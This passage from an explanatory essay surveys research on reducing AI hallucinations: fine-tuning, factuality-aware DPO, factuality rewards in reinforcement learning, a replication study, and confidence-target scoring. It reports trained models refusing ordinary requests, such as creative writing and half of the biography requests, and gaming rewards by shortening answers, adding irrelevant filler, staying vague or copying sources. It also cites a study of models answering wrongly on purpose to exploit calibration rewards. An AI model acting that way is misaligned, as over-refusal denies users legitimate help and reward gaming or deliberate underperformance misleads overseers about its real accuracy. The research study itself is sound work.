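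Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on the rewritten answers and asked for biographies of 500 people. The share of claims that the evidence supported rose from 36% to 56%. The model also refused 252 of the 500 requests, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. FActScore, a common score for this test, rose much more, from 34 to 76, because it counts each refusal as a fully accurate answer. The refusals were mostly well placed, since nearly all concerned people about whom the ordinary model had invented claims. But the model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 asked for creative writing.

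Simpler ways of choosing the training answers helped less. Training on the pretrained model's own answers, which should keep the examples within its knowledge, brought no improvement because those answers also contain its mistakes. Removing claims that the model considered improbable from the training answers raised the share of supported claims to 45%.

In another comparison by Becker and colleagues, every training set had 1,777 ordinary examples and 302 refusals, and only the share of known claims varied. When all the claims that needed factual knowledge were known, the model refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, and the evidence supported 52% of its claims. When half were known, it refused 13, and 40% of its claims were supported. When none were known, it refused 4, and 39% were supported. The 302 refusals therefore had almost no effect once the ordinary answers included unknown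 facts. This suggests that training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess, in addition to causing the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues measured. The comparison is imperfect because the answers with more unknown claims were also shorter.

Later training also changes this behaviour. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, published a copy from each stage, and Becker and colleagues ran the biography test on each. The supported share was 31% after supervised fine-tuning, 46% after preference training and 52% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Refusals rose from 9 to 200 to 229 across the same stages.

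### Preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. It skips the reward model that RLHF needs and uses the model's own probabilities as the score. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ the probability that a fixed copy from before training gives to it. The margin m measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer:

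m = log [π(chosen) / π(rejected)] − log [π₀(chosen) / π₀(rejected)]

loss = −log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At the start the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, m rises to log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 1, the loss then falls to 0.22. The constant β controls how close the model stays to its starting point.

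DPO, like RLHF, teaches the model whatever the judges liked, true or not. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, a judge may prefer "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to the bare answer "Canberra". DPO then makes the model more likely to give the false answer and less likely to give the true one. When they applied ordinary DPO to seven open models, the rate of hallucinated answers rose in four of them, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B. It fell in two and barely changed in the seventh.

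Chaduvula and colleagues' method, F-DPO, corrects the preference pairs before training. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. It is instructed to label an answer hallucinated if it contains even one unverifiable claim or vague passage, or omits a critical fact. If a pair ranks a hallucinated answer above a factual one, F-DPO swaps them. The researchers also had a model insert two or three subtle errors into correct answers to create more pairs that differ mainly in accuracy. The final set had 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them, a factual answer is preferred to a hallucinated one, and in the rest both answers have the same label.

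For those 20,000 pairs, F-DPO also replaces m with m − λ, and the main experiments set λ to 100. In ordinary DPO, a pair has less effect on training as the model comes to favour the chosen answer. With a penalty this large, the effect stays close to full strength until m approaches 100, so training keeps increasing the model's preference for the true answer over the false one.

F-DPO cut the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B from 42.4% to 8.4%, while ordinary DPO cut it to 30.2%. The rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality, on prompts held out from the collection that supplied the training pairs. It therefore counts answers with fairly serious errors rather than individual false claims, and GPT-4o-mini was instructed not to be harsh. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample (r = 0.8), but it also labelled the training data, so F-DPO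 could have trained Qwen3-8B to write answers that this judge in particular scores highly.

Some of the reported examples suggest that the factuality score measures more than truth. GPT-4o-mini gave a score of 1 to an answer that complied with a request to bypass an agency's encryption and 9 to one that objected and offered a lawful alternative, though neither score has much to do with false claims. Qwen3-8B also did unusually poorly on this set of prompts before training, when the judge rated 49% of its answers inadequately helpful.

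On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general prompts, the same model's hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. The other six models' rates changed little, except for the smallest model's, which fell from 11% to 9%. The TruthfulQA results are better evidence that the method can generalize to new questions. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-14B picked the true answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

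### Rewards for accurate answers

Preference pairs are fixed before training starts, whereas reinforcement learning scores answers the model writes during training, so developers can check each new answer against evidence. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a typical system, which handles each answer in four steps.

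1. **Writing.** The model receives an open question, such as a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain why people call this tennis player "The King of Clay". It writes several answers from memory. The documents that contain the facts are available only to the judge.
2. **Extraction.** The judge, a larger language model, splits an answer into separate claims and sets aside greetings, opinions and other text that needs no evidence.
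3. **Checking.** For each claim, the judge looks for a passage in the documents that fully supports it. If it finds none, it marks the claim as unsupported.
4. **Reward and update.** The answer earns 1 if the evidence supports every claim and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for formatting errors and for thin content. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for that question. It then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

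The reward used in the last step strongly affects what the model learns. The table shows how three rewards from the research score four invented answers to the Nadal question.

| Answer | Claims | False claims | All-or-nothing | Share of claims that are true | True claims ÷ (1 + all claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, one slip | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Medium length | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
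| One sentence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Detailed, two slips | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The all-or-nothing reward gives nothing to the detailed answer with nine true claims and full marks to the single sentence. If each claim is true 95% of the time and errors are independent, an answer with one claim earns the reward 95% of the time, one with ten claims 60%, and one with twenty claims 36%. A model can therefore raise its reward by writing less, without becoming more accurate. Length alone does not affect the per-claim share, but a model can still raise it by dropping the claims it is less sure of. The reward in the last column avoids both effects because extra true claims raise it, but it also goes up for true claims that are not about Nadal.

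Wang and colleagues found that rewarding the per-claim share made claims slightly more accurate than the all-or-nothing reward did, but produced few or no additional error-free answers, so they kept the all-or-nothing reward. Training made answers more accurate but also shorter. On LongFact, a test that asks for detailed answers on many subjects, the share of Qwen3-4B's claims that were true rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, while the average answer shrank from 22.6 claims to 14.7. The average answer therefore had about 0.4 false claims instead of 2.3, and 14 true claims instead of 20.

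On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, and the model learned to refuse about 30% of the requests. These figures depend heavily on the details of training. Changing only whether the judge also checked a summary of the model's reasoning gave a final share of 52.2%. With Xiaomi's MiMo-7B as the starting model, the share rose only from 19.1% to 27.2%.

The model learned to avoid false answers faster than it learned to give correct ones. On short trivia questions, the rate of wrong answers fell within the first 40 training steps, but accuracy rose noticeably only later. Wang and colleagues tried two ways to keep answers from getting shorter. They rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, but this barely changed the number of claims, perhaps because the judge marked down the longer originals for their errors. Rewarding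 the number of claims directly produced longer answers, but that version was the least accurate of all.

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) also reports that answers became much shorter within a few training steps under an all-or-nothing reward. It replaces that reward with a weighted score that gives 50% to support from evidence, 40% to covering the points on a checklist, and 10% to relevance. Checklists can also reward worse answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that satisfied the listed criteria better than the original model did, but lost to it when the judges compared the answers without the list. The trained model had become worse at things the list left out, such as factual precision and conciseness, even though the judges applied the list correctly.

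A model can also avoid errors by being vague. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if a search of the evidence finds no contradiction, and 0 otherwise. This avoids penalizing true claims that the search misses, but it also rewards statements like "Nadal had a remarkable career and influenced many players", which contain little that could be contradicted. To limit drift toward vagueness, the method adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. A model that writes from documents it has looked up can also earn the reward by copying them, which *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats as gaming the reward.

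Each of these rewards applies to a whole answer, so when the detailed Nadal answer in the table earns 0, training makes its nine true claims less likely along with the false one. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) score each sentence separately and apply the score to the words in that sentence. Checking every sentence with a language model would be slow, since even a run of 100 updates, with three questions per update, 16 answers per question and five sentences per answer, needs 24,000 checks. Instead, they count how often the subject and object of a sentence appear near each other in Wikipedia. Among 700 sentences they checked by hand, 24% were correct when the count was zero and 81% when it was 20 or more. A sentence loses 0.2 for a count of zero and gains 0.1 for a count of 20 or more, and the model receives a separate reward for a correct final answer.

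This method, CorVer, raised accuracy for all six models on all five tests in the study and trained at least five times as fast as the four rival methods. Average accuracy for Qwen3-4B rose from 28.6% to 33.2%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 9.6 points on average, although co-occurrence counts might be expected to reinforce popular misconceptions, since "mirror" and "bad luck" often appear together. The separate reward for correct answers may have prevented this. The accuracy of the reasoning improved less. On one model, the share of supported claims rose from 83.7% to 85.0%.

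CorVer penalises a refusal as much as a wrong answer, so its gains come from better knowledge rather than more caution. Fan and colleagues also tested four earlier reinforcement learning methods under the same conditions, and three often made the model less accurate. They attribute this partly to the methods' different aims, since some encourage refusals, which the tests did not credit.

### Five methods under equal conditions

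Published gains are hard to compare because each team picks its own model, questions, judge and score. Amatya and colleagues put five methods through the same tests in October 2026:

- **FLAME** fine-tunes a model on its own answers to factual questions, then applies DPO to pairs ranked by the share of supported claims.
- **FactAlign** labels both whole answers and single sentences as good or bad, and uses a form of preference training that does not need pairs.
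- **KnowRL** uses reinforcement learning on short questions, with +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal.
- **FactGRPO** uses reinforcement learning on long answers, with the reward in the last column of the table above and a small bonus for relevance.
- **FAITH** estimates whether the model knows the answer, writes this estimate into the prompt, and gives a reward that depends on it.

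Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each team's experiment with its own model and tests. None of the results fully replicated. FLAME made biographies more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning and DPO did, but by 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6. It also made answers less helpful, although its paper had reported no loss. A judge preferred its answers to the ordinary model's 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. The model released by the FactAlign team did best, making 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the model it started from. When Amatya and colleagues trained their own version on a smaller model, without part of the original data, it did worse than its starting point.

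KnowRL shows that a model's accuracy score can rise while it gives fewer correct answers. The released model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short and difficult factual questions, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, as its developers had reported. But that score leaves out refusals, and the released model refused 93% of the questions, up from 10% for the original model. It answered two of 500 questions correctly, compared with nine for the original model.

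For the main comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and used the same judges and four question sets throughout. The table gives results on three of the question sets. Wrong answers are the total minus correct answers and refusals.

| Model | Wrong on SimpleQA | Wrong on TruthfulQA | Correct on TruthfulQA | Supported claims per biography | Share of biography claims with support |
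|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4% | 47.6% | 41.6% | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 11.7% | 46.8% | 42.4% | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 15.5% | 45.4% | 43.5% | 11.7 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 14.6% | 47.3% | 40.3% | 11.3 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 53.4% | 40.1% | 23.1% | 10.1 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 95.1% | 80.1% | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.4% |

No method was significantly better than the original model on either set of short questions. FAITH has the highest share of supported claims in biographies, but only because its answers shrank from 274 words to about three. Its supervised stage trained the model on short answers from trivia datasets, and the later reinforcement learning did not restore the longer ones. The only other significant gain was in FactGRPO's combined score for accuracy and detail on biographies, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342 after Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims. This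 gain was no longer significant when they changed the number of claims they treated as a complete answer.

For a developer who wants fewer negligent falsehoods, how often a model answers wrongly matters more than its accuracy score. After training with FactGRPO, the model answered many more SimpleQA questions. Its correct answers rose slightly, but its wrong answers rose from 15% to 53%. On TruthfulQA it declined more often, so its accuracy fell by 18 points, but it also gave fewer false answers than the original model. FLAME gave fewer false answers on SimpleQA because it declined more often.

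The FactGRPO reward also gives credit for claims that are irrelevant to the question. When Amatya and colleagues asked a model they had trained with it for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The evidence supported nearly all of these claims, so the answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. When asked about a humorist named Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84. The relevance bonus was at most 0.1, too small to discourage this. Such filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, but it was about as common with the other methods that produced long answers, so the reward may have failed to discourage the filler more than it caused it.

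Reinforcement learning did no better than preference training in this comparison. In both cases the supervised stage had already set the length and format of the answers, and the later stage changed little. On TruthfulQA, for example, FactGRPO's reinforcement learning corrected 38 wrong answers but made 42 right answers wrong.

The study is strong evidence that a developer can't expect a more truthful model from applying one of these methods with little compute, but it is weaker evidence about the methods at full scale. Amatya and colleagues ran each method only once, on a model with 8 billion parameters, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. FactGRPO had 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, on a few graphics processors instead of 40. In the original experiment, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 26% to 47%. A longer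 run might reproduce some of that gain, but the same reward would still encourage filler.

### What the training signal leaves out

The checkers behind these rewards make mistakes that matter for training. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where the two agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted, but only 65% of those it rejected. The checker gives a true claim the same label as a false one if evidence for it isn't easy to find. A reward built on this checker would therefore penalise many true claims, probably most often on obscure subjects. The share of supported claims also depends on the evidence used. It fell by about 20 points, more than any method had changed it, when Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results.

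Better evidence would not help these rewards separate negligent falsehoods from other errors, because none of them depends on whether a model of the time could have known better. They penalize an invented birthplace for a forgotten poet as much as a wrong date for a famous battle. Becker and colleagues come closest to making the distinction by testing what the model can recall, but they use the result to choose training answers, not to judge the model's later answers. Their test also relies on the model's own knowledge, so a misconception that the model repeats consistently counts as something it knows.

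The remaining error rates are far above Hilton's target of at most one negligent falsehood per thousand unhedged claims. The best claim-level result among these experiments, 97.3% on LongFact, leaves 27 false claims per thousand. Not all of the 27 would be negligent, but a search engine can find the answers to LongFact questions. Most of the experiments also used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so they give little evidence of how accurate the same training would make a much larger model that starts with more knowledge.

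The other difficulty is that the methods that reduced false claims most also made the model provide less information. Refusing to answer is sometimes right, and developers can reward models for abstaining in training, but a refusal does not supply the missing fact. All 500 people in Becker and colleagues' biography test have Wikipedia pages, yet their most accurate model declined to write biographies for about half of them. An ordinary assistant with access to Wikipedia would be more useful.

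## Teaching a model when to answer, hedge or decline

Fine-tuning for factuality reduced false claims largely by making small models say less. A better model would decline only when it was likely to be wrong, which requires estimating how likely each of its claims is to be true.

A model's ability to tell when it is unsure matters more than its knowledge for avoiding negligent falsehoods. No model knows everything, and an error that no AI system could have foreseen is not negligent. A model that can tell it is unsure can always avoid the falsehood by hedging the claim, making it less specific or abstaining.

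Models already have some ability to judge when to answer and when to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it gave to its answers. This estimate closely tracked how often the model was wrong, and it was the best predictor of when the model would abstain. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain at 77% confidence, although nobody had given it a threshold.

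### Why pretrained models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that pretraining leads to such errors even if every statement in the training text is true.

If a model's training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, the model cannot tell the true date from a random wrong one. When it is shown the true date half the time and a wrong date the other half, it misjudges half of them. When it is asked for the date instead, it has no basis for choosing among 365 options, so it is wrong almost every time. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, a model that matches its training text well produces errors at least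 about twice as often as it would misjudge statements in an even mix of true and false ones.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing in this way with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays mentioned in further text of the same kind would be new to the model. A model trained only to continue text writes a date anyway, so they expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

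This does not explain all invented facts. Models often make up references, yet few references should appear only once, because websites, CVs and other publications mention most published works repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store references less reliably than a database does.

Fine-tuning can still remove these errors. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would predict web text poorly, so developers have to train a model away from imitating that text to make it abstain at the right times.

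### Why tests reward guessing

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by test scores, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so it beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, grades answers out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an answer that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations, so admitting ignorance could score lower than making something up.

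*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of this work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

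The same scoring discourages developers from adopting methods that reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of early 2026 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, for example from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. They then told the models that a right answer earned full credit, abstaining half credit and a wrong answer none. On an equivalent scale of 1, 0 and −1 points, the method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also raised the other three models' scores.

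More capable models will not remove the incentive to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out that some questions have no available answer, however large the model or well it searches. A test that gives no credit for abstaining rewards guessing on those questions too.

### The scoring rule for a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence target t and how the test will score the answer. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is

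c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence c exceeds the target t, so answering is better above the target and abstaining is better below it. A target of 0 gives the usual scoring, under which a guess never lowers the score.

| Target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 95% confidence | Expected score at 99.95% confidence |
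|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 999 | −49 | 0.50 |

Many exams for people have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. A test can also give partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.75, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence is above 75%, the same threshold as when a wrong answer loses 3 points.

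A model needs the rule stated in the question to know how cautious to be. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. If the penalty is not stated, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher can depend on which penalty the testers chose. With a stated target, one model can be the best at every level of caution. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration, and their four models lacked it. At targets of 0.75 and 0.9, where a wrong answer loses 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

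### What a 99.9% target requires

Hilton's target allows one negligent falsehood per thousand unhedged claims. A model can meet it without hedging every claim it is less than 99.9% sure of, because the target is an average over all its unhedged claims. If a model answers only when its confidence is above t, and its confidence is accurate, its average accuracy is higher than t, since t is only the minimum.

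Suppose 95% of a model's unhedged claims are 99.99% likely to be true, and the other 5% are 98.5% likely to be true. The average is

0.95 × 0.9999 + 0.05 × 0.985 = 0.99916

This model would meet the target with a threshold of 98%. Raising the threshold to 99.9% would make it hedge or drop 50 claims in every thousand, about 49 of them true, to prevent less than one falsehood.

The lower threshold works only because most of the claims are easy. If half of them were 98.5% likely to be true, as they might be in conversations about rare diseases, the model would state about 7.6 falsehoods per thousand. A developer who wants to meet the average target on every subject has to use a higher threshold on harder subjects, or 99.9% everywhere. The average also doesn't reflect how serious each error is. A 98.5% chance of being right may be good enough for a film's release date but unacceptable for a drug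 dose, and evaluators could judge a false dose negligent even if the model met its overall target.

### Training a model to state its confidence

In an early attempt, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer arithmetic questions and state its confidence, either as a percentage or as one of five words from "lowest" to "highest". The target confidence for each question was GPT-3's measured accuracy on questions of that type. This label is rough, since 10 × 10 gets a low confidence if GPT-3 usually fails at multiplying two-digit numbers. But it let the model learn about its own weaknesses instead of copying how people express doubt.

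Researchers trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers, using about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, and tested it on other kinds. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its stated confidence was off by 16 points on average, while the probabilities it gave to its answers were off by 34. On multiplication and division, however, its stated confidence was off by 19 points, and a constant confidence level would have been off by only 8.5. Stating confidence in words worked about as well as stating it in numbers.

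Since then, reinforcement learning has made the problem more pressing. A reward for right answers alone treats a lucky guess and a sure answer alike. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore reward the stated confidence as well. In their method, called RLCR, the model reasons about the question, gives an answer, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

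1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

The squared terms are the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and is then p². The model is therefore rewarded both for stating its confidence accurately and for finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

This balance is easy to upset. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that a model can exploit by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting almost no confidence. If the Brier score is the only reward, a model with a 60% chance of being right gets −0.24 on average for an honest attempt and about 0 for a deliberate error. Adding a point for correctness removes this incentive, but doubling the weight of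 the Brier score restores it for any question the model has less than an even chance of answering correctly. Tan and colleagues found that models learned to exploit such rewards on ordinary datasets.

They also show that Kalai's rule and RLCR are closely related. A model that reports 70% confidence is in effect willing to answer at every target below 70%. If a developer adds up the scores from Kalai's rule at those targets, giving higher targets less weight, the total can equal the RLCR reward. Other weights produce rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, which tends to make models underconfident, or the reverse, which tends to make them overconfident. Penalising overconfidence more is the safer way to keep negligent falsehoods rare, but it will cause more unnecessary hedging.

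Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B with questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy. The average gap was 37 points after ordinary reinforcement learning and 3 after RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%.

### Training a model to follow a target

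A model can also learn when to answer or abstain without stating its confidence as a number. The simplest way is to fix the rewards in advance, which also fixes the confidence threshold above which answering has a higher expected reward than declining. For short questions, Wang and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so the threshold was 10%. KnowRL's rewards of 2, 1 and −1 put it at two-thirds.

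Even Wang's low threshold prevented many errors. Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%. The model had answered only 2.7% of those questions correctly, so it was right to decline most of them. Its success rate at recognising maths problems with no solution also rose, from 5.5% to 74.2%.

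A fixed reward teaches a model only one level of caution. An earlier project tried to teach every level by putting a random confidence target in each prompt and scoring the answer with Kalai's rule, but the model ignored the target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this failure to GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

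Suppose six of eight answers are right and two are wrong. With a target of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, and with a target of 0.9 they are 1 and −9. After the division, both cases give the same training signal, 0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one, so the larger penalty has no effect. The target still has some effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

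He and colleagues leave out the division. In the example, a wrong answer now counts −1.5 at the lower target and −7.5 at the higher one. But the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1, so a few high-target questions can dominate training. The researchers therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, which leaves the decision to answer or abstain unchanged. They raise b from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first gets a strong signal about the target and later a steadier one.

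They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematical. Averaged over eight tests, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions on which the model abstained from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still nine points below the higher target. On competition mathematics, raising the target removed wrong answers much faster than right ones. Training covered targets only up to 0.9 and the competition mathematics tests went up to 0.95, and nobody has shown that the method works at 0.999.

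RLCR faces a different obstacle at that level. The RLCR model that He and colleagues trained gave confidences only in steps of 0.1, so a user could not tell from them whether a claim was 95% or 99.9% likely to be true.

### New topics and long answers

Confidence training carries over only partly to new subjects. Damani and colleagues tested their model on six kinds of question it had not trained on, including trivia, science and mathematics. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 40 before any reinforcement learning. A gap of 21 points is still much too large for Hilton's target.

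Obscure facts are the hardest case. A larger model that He and colleagues trained, Qwen3-30B-A3B, fell short of the stated target by an average of only 0.1 points across all test questions, but by 37 points on SimpleQA, where always abstaining would have scored better. When it had to answer every SimpleQA question, it got 8% right, so at most targets it should have declined nearly all of them. Its training questions covered mathematics and reasoning over supplied text, which may have taught it little about the limits of its memory. Wang and colleagues did train on trivia, and their model made far fewer errors on SimpleQA.

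It is also unclear whether training the model itself is better than adding a filter afterwards. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with a separately trained selector that decides which answers to keep. Its clearest result was that the model answered more TriviaQA questions with fewer errors when using the selector than when using a simple confidence cutoff.

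Some errors come with no sign of doubt. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked models the same question in many wordings and with different settings. Some wrong answers became right in some versions, while others stayed wrong and confident in all of them. The 14 methods they tested were worse at detecting and correcting these persistent errors than the others. Asking a model twice and comparing the answers will also miss them. Signals from the model's internal activity were more useful than anything it wrote, so a developer might need to train on those signals to make the model hedge.

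Most of this training uses questions with one short answer. In a longer answer, readers can't tell from "I'm 60% sure of this biography" which claims to check. Tan and colleagues describe a method that asks the model to state its confidence after every sentence and rewards that confidence according to whether a judge finds the sentence correct.

Wang and colleagues report that the caution their models learned on short questions carried over to biographies. But their training also rewarded long answers with no false claims, so the short questions may not explain the result. A model writing a long answer also has options besides answering or abstaining, such as leaving out a doubtful detail or replacing "30 September" with "in autumn". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" gives no credit for such choices.

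### Hedging too much

*Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* limits hedging to what most people would find reasonable. The scoring rule suggests a more exact standard, in which a hedge is reasonable if the claim's chance of being true is below the threshold for its subject and the wording tells the reader which claim is in doubt and roughly how much. "I think the treaty dates from 1648, but I'm less sure of the month" gives the reader this information, unlike a notice under every answer that AI can make mistakes.

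Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. If it adds "I may be wrong" to all of them, the reader learns only that each claim is 95% likely to be true and has to check all 1,000 to find the errors. Another assistant makes the same claims but hedges only 100, including 49 of the false ones. Its reader can check those 100 and rely on the other 900, of which one is false. The second assistant is far more useful because it hedges selectively, and its unhedged claims come close to Hilton's figure.

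The usual measure of calibration does not distinguish these assistants. If the first reports 95% confidence in everything and the second reports 51% for its hedged claims and 99.9% for the rest, both are almost perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which is the average squared error, does distinguish them because it also depends on how well a model separates true claims from false ones. It is 0.048 for the first assistant and 0.026 for the second.

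Excessive abstaining is easier to measure, because testers can tell the model to answer every question and count how many more it gets right. When Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, its right answers on SimpleQA rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible. Becker and colleagues' training left a model declining creative-writing requests, and that model would fail a similar check on ordinary tasks.

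He et al. combine wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions in one score. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t, and abstaining scores 0, so an overcautious model misses points. Their 4-billion-parameter model kept closer to its targets than the RLCR model of the same size, but it scored lower, at 0.214 against 0.235. At 30 billion parameters, their model did better on both measures.

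Any such measure has to count hedged errors separately from confident ones. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of papers with "hallucination" in the title define it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

Their labels would need to change before anyone used them to count negligent falsehoods. The labels apply to whole questions rather than single answers, and if a model never gets a question right but expresses doubt in any version of it, they do not count its error as a hallucination. A model might state a false date confidently when asked normally, but say "I don't know" when the prompt invites it to. The confident answer is a strong candidate for a negligent falsehood, because the model could evidently have recognised its doubt.

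### Whether users prefer confident answers

A common objection is that people like confident answers, so an assistant that admits doubt will lose users to one that does not. It would then fail Hilton's condition of competitiveness. Even before release, training on human preferences could make a model less likely to admit doubt if raters mark hedged answers down.

The objection is strong against an assistant that hedges everything, but weaker against one that hedges a tenth of its claims and is right about nearly all the rest, because it can be more direct than a typical chatbot most of the time. People may also prefer a confident answer only while they believe it. Someone who relied on an invented court case would presumably rather have been told that the assistant could not find one.

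Stated targets would let users choose their own threshold. Someone writing a pub quiz could ask for a best guess, and a pharmacist could set a high threshold. But Kalai and colleagues note that users rarely state a threshold, so developers have to choose a default. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but do not specify by how much, which determines the threshold.

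Developers also compete on published scores, and an assistant that abstains looks worse on most of them even if its users are happier. Changing the scoring would remove that penalty without changing what users prefer, but it would not help people who ignore warnings. Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding a doubtful answer from these people may be better than giving it with low confidence, so the right choice between hedging and declining depends partly on who is asking.

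## Letting the model look things up and cite sources

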